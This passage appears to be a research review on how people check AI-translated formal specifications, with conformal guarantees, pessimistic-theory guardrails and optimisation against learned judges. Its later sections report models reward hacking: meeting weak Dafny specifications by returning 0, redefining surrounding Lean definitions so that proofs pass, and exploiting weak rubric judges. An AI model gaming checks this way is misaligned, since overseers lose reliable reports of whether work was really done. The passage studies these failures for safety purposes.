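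Software can find runs that distinguish two formulas. The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) first tries all runs up to a fixed length, starting with the shortest. If the formulas agree on all of these, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which they disagree.

### How well distinguishing runs work

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad et al., 2026) describes PICK, a tool that helps a user choose among several candidate specifications, which a language model can supply. PICK shows the user two examples at a time. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK drops any candidate that conflicts with two of these decisions. The process ends when one candidate has enough support or none remain.

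The team tested PICK on access-control policies, which determine what each person may do with particular files or machines. One group of 50 people chose a policy from a list. Two other groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list visible and one without it.

| Policy | Chose from a list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% correct | 66% | 70% |
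| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples helped in every case, but only the two accounting gains and the gain for grading with the list visible were statistically significant. Results were similar for regular expressions (patterns for matching text). In the list-only group, none of the 13 people who regularly used them solved both of the hardest problems.

In one of those problems, every candidate was wrong. Of the people who chose from a list, 26% noticed this, while 66% to 70% of those who judged examples eliminated every candidate. Some of this success may come from a tendency to reject too many candidates. In the policy study, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every policy, even though one was correct. This mistake is fairly safe, because the user ends up with no policy instead of a wrong one.

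For LTL, Prasad and colleagues did not require participants to know the logic, and used wrong formulas from the two earlier studies as candidates. With PICK, participants reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the LTL-trained participants in the earlier studies. Most of the advantage came from the "exactly one" problem. The comparison favours PICK because its candidates always included a correct formula, whereas the trained participants had to write theirs from scratch.

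A language model may produce hundreds of candidates for one difficult requirement. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou et al., 2026) describes a tool, ARTEMIS, that looks for runs that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so a person who says whether such a run should be allowed eliminates about half of them. In one example, three runs narrowed nine candidates to one. On requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 runs, while an earlier tool, LTLTalk, needed up to 93. On average, however, LTLTalk needed only 1.74 times as many runs as ARTEMIS.

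A program, rather than a person, judged all of these runs according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. When each answer eliminates half of the candidates, one wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula. Someone who misjudged 8% of runs, as the symposium respondents did, would judge 11 in a row correctly only about 40% of the time. PICK's rule of two conflicts protects against a single mistake but requires more answers. People who found the right formula among nine candidates judged a median of 14 runs.

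Distinguishing runs also cannot lead to a correct formula if none of the candidates is correct. For 14% of the requirements, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced no acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts, though newer models would probably do better. Mendoza and colleagues added experts' formulas to the candidates for the comparison with LTLTalk.

### Paraphrases, partial corrections and simulations

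The evidence for other aids is weaker. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees. The participants preferred the text, but neither format significantly improved their scores. The text translated each formula almost symbol by symbol, so a more natural paraphrase from a language model might work better.

nl2spec lets users correct a specification fragment by fragment, but Cosler and colleagues did not test whether users can find the errors themselves. Mendoza and colleagues argue that checking even a fragment can be as hard as writing it. The surveys of LTL users suggest that reading LTL is somewhat easier than writing it, though still far from reliable.

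Simulation shows runs that a single formula allows. NASA's FRET and STL Debugger both do this, and STL Debugger can plot or animate the runs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who had backgrounds in logic, found STL Debugger helpful for refining their formulas for dangerous traffic situations. This is their own experience and not a user study. Simulation can miss an error, because every run it shows for the wrong pump formula might happen to contain just one dose. A distinguishing run avoids this problem only if another candidate formula gets the number of doses right.

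### Policies too long to read

The formulas in these studies were short. The longest specification in the capture-the-flag experiments had 97 symbols, and the LTL questions usually fitted on one line. But real access-control policies can cover hundreds of roles, and Prasad and colleagues expect that nobody would meaningfully compare several versions of a policy hundreds of lines long.

Someone who reads every rule could still miss problems that arise when rules interact. One rule might let a customer-service agent change the email address on an account, and another might let it send a password-reset link to that address. Each looks harmless, but together they could let a stranger take over the account. A policy with 300 rules has 44,850 pairs, and some problems involve three or more rules.

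Reviewers can use a solver to examine the combined consequences of all the rules in a long policy. For example, they might check whether the policy allows any sequence of actions that gives a reset link to someone who has not proved their identity. If it does, the solver can return a short example, which is much easier to judge than 300 rules. When an AI revises a policy, *change-impact analysis* can find requests that have different outcomes under the old and new versions, so reviewers can concentrate on what changed. Each request is short however long the policy is, because it only specifies who wants to do what to which resource.

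These tools still depend on people asking the right questions. Prasad and colleagues know of no formal user study of how well people do with existing change-impact tools.

### When the English itself is wrong

The LTL surveys measured whether people could match a formula to an English sentence. In capture the flag, people had to decide whether a formula would achieve a goal, which is closer to what a safety reviewer has to do. A formula can match its English requirement and still fail to achieve the goal. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them.

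Distinguishing runs can help people discover that they have not decided what they want. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a pattern that should match the countries of North America. Showing the user a Caribbean country would force them to decide whether Caribbean countries count. A better language model could not settle this, because the answer depends on the user's purpose.

However, distinguishing runs would not reveal a danger that every candidate overlooks, like the dry water tank. For example, both pump formulas allow the pump to give its one dose to a patient who has already had a dose by hand. Even if the tool showed this case, the run would include only the pump's doses, so nothing in it would look wrong. Mendoza and colleagues deliberately keep their runs simple, with 3.3 variables on average. This makes the runs easier to judge but removes details that might remind a reviewer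 of something missing.

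## Using several candidate specifications instead of one

If a translator offers several formulas and nobody can tell which is right, a system can keep them all and act only in ways that every candidate allows. If at least one candidate is faithful, a system that satisfies them all cannot violate the requirement. Therefore

**P(requirement violated although all candidates met) ≤ P(no candidate is faithful)**

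This helps only if the right-hand side is small and the system can still do something useful while satisfying all the candidates. For example, a robot that had to satisfy both stairwell formulas could not guarantee the one with strong until.

### A set that probably contains the right formula

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit the right-hand side by using past cases with known answers to decide how many candidates to keep. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to translate robot instructions into LTL. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries a language model ten times for the next symbol and treats each symbol's share of the answers as the model's confidence in that symbol.

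People first supply the right formulas for n calibration instructions. Each instruction then gets a score:

r = 1 − (lowest share that the right symbol received at any step, from either of two models)

A high score means that at some step, at least one model rarely gave the right symbol. If α is the acceptable failure rate, the threshold is

**q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores**

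where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new instruction, the system keeps every symbol whose share is at least 1 − q.

With 200 calibration instructions and a 95% target, q is the 191st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every symbol that a model gave at least 30% of the time. The score of a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 201 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When it is at most q, the set contains the right symbol at every step.

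If the first model's set contains only one symbol, the system uses that symbol. Otherwise it queries the second model and keeps only the symbols in both sets. If several remain, a person chooses. If none remain, or the person sees that the right one is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Suppose the system is translating the stairwell rule and weak until is one of the permitted symbols. The first model gives strong until six times and weak until four times, so both remain candidates. The second gives strong until nine times and weak until once, so only strong until remains. The system then uses strong until without asking anyone, even if the manual's author meant weak until.

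Sundarsingh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the first model and DeepSeek v3 as the second. They calibrated on delivery and transport tasks, then tested on similar tasks and on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions.

| Target | Correct, similar tasks | Formulas needing a person | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
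| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On similar tasks, the method came very close to its targets. Taking GPT-4o's most frequent symbol at each step gave 87.4%. People had much less work to do with the second model, since without it 30% to 37% of formulas needed human help.

The guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration data, but those for the unfamiliar tasks did not. At the 99% target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of formulas needing a person's help rose only from 4% to 6%. Requests for help are therefore a poor warning that the guarantee no longer applies. In most of the failures, the right symbol was missing from one or both models' sets.

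The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right symbol, which the studies of LTL users give reason to doubt. The right symbol is the one that matches how the people who labelled the calibration data understood the instruction. One instruction was to avoid a region until reaching a certain street "while" making a delivery. This could mean that the robot may make the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted only the first reading as correct. They note that a user who reads such instructions differently also departs from the calibration data.

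### Accepting one formula or none

Robot planners usually need a single formula rather than a set, so *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the decision to accept or withhold whatever formula a translator produces. Its suspicion score averages two measures: how far a back-translation of the formula differs from the original request, as judged by a language model, and how much five repeated translations disagree.

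The system accepts formulas with scores up to a threshold. It chooses the highest threshold for which

**(wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

With 600 calibration requests and α = 10%, at most 59 wrong formulas can pass the threshold. The theorem then gives at most a 10% chance that a new request leads to an accepted, wrong formula, again assuming that new requests resemble the calibration requests. The table shows how many formulas the system accepted at this limit. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic that can also describe where objects are. The error rates vary with the difficulty of the requests.

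| Language | Translator | Translator's error rate | Accepted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | 42%–55% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| LTL | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | 50%–65% | 0% | 100% |
| SpaTiaL | Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 4%–31% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

The 10% limit is a share of all requests, including those that the system withholds. If the STL system reached this limit, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas would be wrong, or about 29%. A safety engineer would probably care more about this figure than about the 10%. The score does help, since the system could have accepted only about 21% of formulas at random within the same limit. With a perfect score, it could have accepted a little over 60%.

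Even when the repeated STL translations all agreed, 37.5% were wrong. Back-translation caught some of these errors but was only slightly better than chance at telling the wrong formulas from the right ones.

A conformal guarantee can hold even when the models share mistakes, because the calibration data include the right answers. If the models often agree on wrong formulas during calibration, the system must withhold more formulas or, in Sundarsingh and colleagues' version, keep larger sets. This makes the system less useful, as the LTL row shows. The guarantee fails when the models share mistakes on new requests that they did not share on the calibration data.

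To reduce this risk, SCP-NL2TL filters out requests that look unlike earlier ones before translation. In six tests that calibrated the system on STL requests of one difficulty and ran it on another, the filter lowered the rate of accepted errors in five. In the sixth, the rate stayed at 15.1% because the filter removed only 2.6% of the requests. Even when the difficulty didn't change, the rate was above 10% at two of the three levels. The theorem limits only the average rate over possible calibration samples, so the rate for a single sample can exceed that limit.

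A better translator would let the system accept more formulas, but a stricter error limit requires more labelled data however good the translator is. Even if the system accepts no wrong formulas among n labelled translations, 1/(n + 1) must be at most the error limit α, so a limit of one in a million would require about a million labelled translations.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a form of caution that doesn't require the future to resemble the past. The system keeps many *theories*, each of which gives a probability of harm for any action. Theories can differ on how the world works and on what counts as harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicted the data, giving its *posterior* probability.

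To decide whether an action is safe, the system ranks the theories by posterior probability. It calls a theory plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α sets the level of caution and is not a failure rate.) The bound is

**P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | action, theory i) among plausible theories i**

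The real risk is no greater than the risk according to the most pessimistic plausible theory. This bound holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. Because the true theory generated the data, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never does, its posterior stays above α, and since all the posteriors add up to 1, the true theory always counts as plausible.

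Suppose an assistant considers recommending a painkiller:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult, and harm means injury | 69% | 0.1% |
| The user is a child, and harm means injury | 30% | 4% |
| Any drug advice without a referral to a doctor is harm | 1% | 100% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is about 2.3%, so a system that compared this average with a 3% limit would send the reply. With α = 0.02, the first two theories are plausible, the bound is 4%, and the system withholds the reply. With α = 0.005, the third theory is also plausible and the bound is 100%, so an interpretation that is almost certainly wrong would block every such reply.

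The theorem often requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million, so the plausible set will include some very unlikely theories. The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the system can calculate the posteriors exactly. If every theory on the list makes the same mistake about what harm is, so does the most pessimistic one. Neither changing α nor collecting more data fixes this, because neither adds a theory to the list.

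Keeping several theories helps when the data cannot distinguish between them. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of such data can favour the first over the second. With a small enough α, both very probably stay in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can refuse to tamper even though the second theory does not count it as harm.

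### Caution in an exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each with a random reward, and the game explodes if a reward exceeds a set limit. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which actions give the highest rewards, and learns from the rewards it receives. A guardrail rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high.

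With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true theory's prior was 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail is very cautious.

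The game exaggerates the downside of caution, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately made high rewards dangerous. Still, they list limiting overcaution as an open problem. Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden under a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. But a language model can in principle write infinitely many outputs, so the theorem does not show how often users would notice the wrongly blocked ones.

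### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements in ordinary language are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe", so that the predictor learns to estimate what is true rather than what people would say.

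Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, represent harm as an event H that the designers describe in natural language. They don't translate it into a single formula. Instead, the predictor's posterior is meant to cover several readings of the description. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the estimated probability of H if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent:

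**increase = log-odds(H if it answers) − log-odds(H if it stays silent)**

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

This rule uses the average over readings, not the most pessimistic one, so an unlikely reading cannot block an answer on its own unless the threshold is low. But because the rule uses log-odds, it is sensitive to small increases in probability when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent, an answer that doubles it raises the log-odds by about 0.7. An answer that is harmless on most readings but certainly harmful on a reading with 1% probability raises them by about 2.4.

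The paper also proves a bound, but on something different from the 2024 one. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of H too much even with the guardrail in place:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would reward this. The bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, so it gives no protection if that posterior misses a hazard. They say they do not resolve whether designers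 have chosen the right H.

The argument is theoretical, and the paper sets requirements for preparing the training data without giving a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the system as still under construction. The exploding game tested guardrails, but it defined harm as a reward above a known number, so it did not test whether a posterior can capture the right meaning of a phrase like "harmful advice".

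## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned specification

The error rates in earlier sections mostly describe ordinary outputs, which nobody selected for passing the specification. But developers often train a model until it passes, or generate many plans and keep the one that scores best. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is then a poor guide, because both methods favour outputs that the specification wrongly accepts. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

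### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans a system generates is harmful but gets a higher score from the judge than any good plan. If a developer generates n plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is harmful is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Plans generated | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

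The judge and the system are the same in every row. A test on 10,000 random plans would miss the problem 37% of the time, and the resulting certificate could still be correct for random plans. But the second term of the two-term bound, the probability that harm occurs even though the specification is met, has risen from 0.01% to almost 100%.

Plans that fool the judge do not always score best. If the judge gives only a yes or no and the developer uses the first plan it accepts, the risk depends on how rare good plans are. About 0.1% of accepted plans are harmful when 1 plan in 10 is good, but 10 in 11 are harmful when the task is so hard that only 1 plan in 100,000 is good.

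In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that a small language model judging translations of mathematics into Lean rejected 92% of wrong translations for school-level problems and 80% for undergraduate problems. The chance that it rejects all of eight wrong attempts at the same problem falls to 52% and 16%, respectively. The eight-attempt figures are the single-attempt rates raised to the eighth power, which is valid only if the model's mistakes are independent. If it tends to make the same mistake on every attempt at a problem, the fall would be smaller.

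*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) objects to relying on tests alone because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The same objection applies to a learned judge inside a specification. Carefully crafted text can fool language-model judges, and a model in training may find such text without anyone intending it.

### The overoptimisation curve

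Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. The team trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell:

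**best of n replies: gold score = d(α − βd)**

**reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)**

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes the damage from going too far. For best of n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at about 150 replies and lose a third of that peak gain by 60,000. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 replies, and the formula then predicted the results up to 60,000.

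Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Random noise in the proxy could not explain the fall in the gold score, because under simple assumptions about the noise the score would still rise, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the 2022 models could not do.

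Training the reward model on more data improves performance, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant factor, further optimisation brings no benefit. Doubling the useful K therefore requires squaring M, for example by going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

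### Training against language-model judges

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a language model to judge replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared each judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies. On the untrained model's replies, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

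At regular points in training, the team looked at criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit, and measured how much of this new credit all three stronger models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15%–21%, no upward trend | 19%–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

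A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and little penalised errors. All of these judges are language models, and the team ran each configuration only once, but the difference between the two preferences is too large to be explained by small errors in judging.

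*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Averaging several verdicts from the same judge would reduce the noise but leave the bias, and training can increase the bias.

Tuning the judge is also a form of optimisation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

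### Passing the verifier without doing the task

A verifier applies a formula exactly, so it makes no errors of judgement for a system to exploit. But the formula may require too little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case in which a model must produce 12 digits, each 1 or 2, and the verifier checks only the last two. It accepts 1,024 of the 4,096 possible answers, only one of which is right. All 1,024 earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the right one.

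The same thing happened with real specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs raised its average reward on held-out problems from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that changed the specification received no reward, but some of the improvement still came from programs that satisfied the specification without implementing the intended solution. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. These examples come from an inspection of five problems, so they do not show how much of the gain came from such programs.

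A model can also change what a theorem means without editing its text. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write Lean proofs, whose pass rate jumped around the 80th training step. The checks confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit the surrounding definitions and commands. In the pump example, this would be like keeping the sentence "The pump gives exactly one dose" but redefining "dose". Of 1,024 attempts, 999 passed the old checks, but 286 passed a stricter one that also inspected the surrounding code. After the team repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80, 499 attempts passed the stricter check, while another 203 passed the old checks but failed the stricter one.

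### When one model writes both the specification and the solution

A model that writes its own specification has an even easier way to pass. Suppose it writes a trivial specification 1% of the time and a faithful one otherwise. It can always prove the trivial ones but only 10% of the faithful ones. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the share of trivial specifications grows from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. This happens whether or not the model intends it. Getting better at proving faithful specifications would slow the growth, but they would still be at a disadvantage until the model could prove nearly all of them.

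FormaRL came close to optimising a system against a learned specification. When Huang and colleagues rewarded a translator only for producing valid Lean, it soon gave the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. They prevented this collapse by adding a language model to the reward to judge whether each statement matched the meaning of the original problem. The share of undergraduate problems whose translations passed both checks rose from 4% to 26%.

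Having a separate author write the specification removes this incentive if that author gains nothing when the proof succeeds. A second copy of the same model would have the same incentive as a single author if it were rewarded for the pair's joint success. Even without a shared reward, the two copies may misread the requirement in the same way.

When writing specifications is the task itself, developers have to reward it directly. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Their reward gives up to 0.2 points for a specification that compiles, another 0.3 if the program provably meets it, and up to 0.5 for rejecting wrong outputs. Without a further rule, a specification that permits everything would earn 0.5, more than the 0.2 for a sensible one that the verifier could not prove. The team therefore gave zero to trivial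 specifications and to any attempt that added assumptions or changed the program.

For a program that finds the largest number in a list, one wrong output was 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. In a test with a small model, these examples raised the share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected from 19.1% to 22.2%. Rewarding only the rejection of wrong outputs, and not proof, raised it to 29.4%, but the model wrote fewer provable specifications than before training. The examples also treat the program's own output as correct, so a faithful specification of a buggy program would score badly.

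*Re:Form* (2025) instead rewards a specification for being provably at least as strong as a reference. This prevents the model from weakening the specification below the reference, but the reference may be weak. In one of SpecRL's examples, the reference caught only two of eight wrong outputs from a search program. A model trained with the *Re:Form* method earned the full reward for a specification that caught five, so catching more would not have increased its reward.

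### Freezing the specification

If developers fix the specification before anyone builds the system, the system cannot weaken it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the model a fixed specification and compare it with the one in each submission. A second check looks for assumptions that replace proof. The scores make cheating worse than an honest failure:

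| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

Training under these rules raised the share of held-out Dafny problems the model solved from 66.1% to 93.5%, counting only submissions that passed both checks. Protecting the specification did not stop the model from learning. In a harder test, the model had to repair a real software project and write a verified program describing the repair. It verified the description in 88.1% of cases, but the proof did not cover the repair itself, which passed the project's own tests in only 72.5%.

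Freezing a specification does not help if it was weak from the start, like the one that a program could meet by returning 0. *Automating Formal Verification* found this problem, then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful and neither too easy nor too revealing. Training on these reached a reward of only 0.247, which later fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower reward does not show how much of the original improvement came from weak specifications.

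### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

A yes-or-no specification offers no further reward once a system meets it. The tank controller gains nothing by keeping the water at 50 litres instead of 95, so there is no pressure to keep exploiting the formula. This would be like stopping on Gao and colleagues' curves before the gold score falls.

A system may still have to search for a long time before it finds anything acceptable, as in the hard-task case above. It also usually has another goal with no upper limit. If a company trains an assistant to sell as much as possible and requires a judge to accept every reply, training still rewards any harmful reply that sells more and that the judge fails to catch.

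It is hard to know when to stop training against a graded judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended, long after the stronger judges' scores had peaked. They found a better signal by comparing the probability that the model itself assigns to rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in context. This signal peaked within 100 steps of the stronger judges' scores in all four runs.

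### Retraining the judge

Developers can also look for outputs that fool the judge, label them correctly and retrain the judge on them. If this cuts the share of fooling plans from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the chance of finding one among 100,000 plans falls from almost 100% to about 10%. A search through 10 million plans would still almost certainly find one, so the benefit depends on how many plans the system searches.

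Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Going from 10 rounds to 100 would therefore add the same amount as going from one to 10. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

Some teams look for weaknesses before training starts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to repair rubrics, and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the rubric varies during training. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that verifiers designed for particular coding tasks can effectively suppress this kind of cheating, although it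 regards every verifier as only a proxy for what people want.

Freezing the judge gives the system a fixed target to optimise against, but retraining the judge creates a new specification, so any earlier guarantee applies only to the old one. Certificates of a judge's accuracy, such as those of Lamb and colleagues, also apply only to the judge as it was before retraining.

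## Does a guarantee relative to a learned specification still guarantee anything?

A sceptic can argue that a proof relative to a learned specification is worth no more than a test. The argument has three premises:

1. A guarantee is valuable because it replaces trust in how a network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. A learned specification must also handle inputs that nobody has tried, and people can trust it there only because it did well in tests.
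3. A proof is no stronger than its weakest assumption.

The sceptic concludes that the proof adds nothing to testing. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar complaint about guaranteed safe AI in general: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification as one method among several. Some researchers who put neural networks into specifications concede part of the point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative models to describe realistic changes to images, says the guarantee's dependence on the quality of the network in the specification is an "obvious limitation".

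Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. They would show that a proof is no better than the tests of the specification, but the alternative to a proof is to test the system. A proof moves the problem from the system to the specification, which is worthwhile if the specification is easier to test than the system, or if its test results stay valid for longer.

### Counterexamples and explicit assumptions

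The main reason for wanting proofs is that tests miss things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, not machine-checked proofs, so the comparison supports mathematical modelling more than formal guarantees.

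A failed proof attempt can still be useful, because the verifier may return a counterexample. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes counterexamples as valuable products of verification. They are useful even if the specification network is poor. If a solver finds an image for which the detector reports a stop sign but the car does not brake, a person can look at the image, see which network is wrong and correct it. Testers could also find disagreements by running both networks on a million photographs, but a solver can search images that nobody has photographed.

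A proof also requires engineers to write down their assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Software can then monitor some of these assumptions while the system runs. Suppose the water tank's world model is wrong on 1% of days because of a bad gauge or a sticking valve. If a monitor detects 95% of these faults in time and shuts off the supply, a fault goes undetected on only 0.05% of days.

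Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, recommends such monitors in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment under that post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" The objection is fair against claims of an unconditional guarantee. But if a guarantee holds only when the gauge is accurate, engineers know to monitor the gauge's accuracy, and doing so makes the guarantee more useful.

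This benefit is smaller for learned predicates. A car cannot directly monitor whether its stop-sign detector is right about the current image, because that would require a better detector. It can monitor only indirect signs of a mistake, such as a large reconstruction error from an autoencoder or a disagreement between the detector and the map.

### Which learned parts need trust

A learned component does not need to be trustworthy if a verifier can check its output. *Neural certificates*, for example, can prove that a controller never lets a system reach an unsafe state. A network produces a function that assigns a number to every state, and a verifier checks that the number is at most zero in every starting state, above zero in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. If all three conditions hold, the system cannot reach an unsafe state. A function that violates any of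 them fails the check, so a bad function does not lead to a false guarantee.

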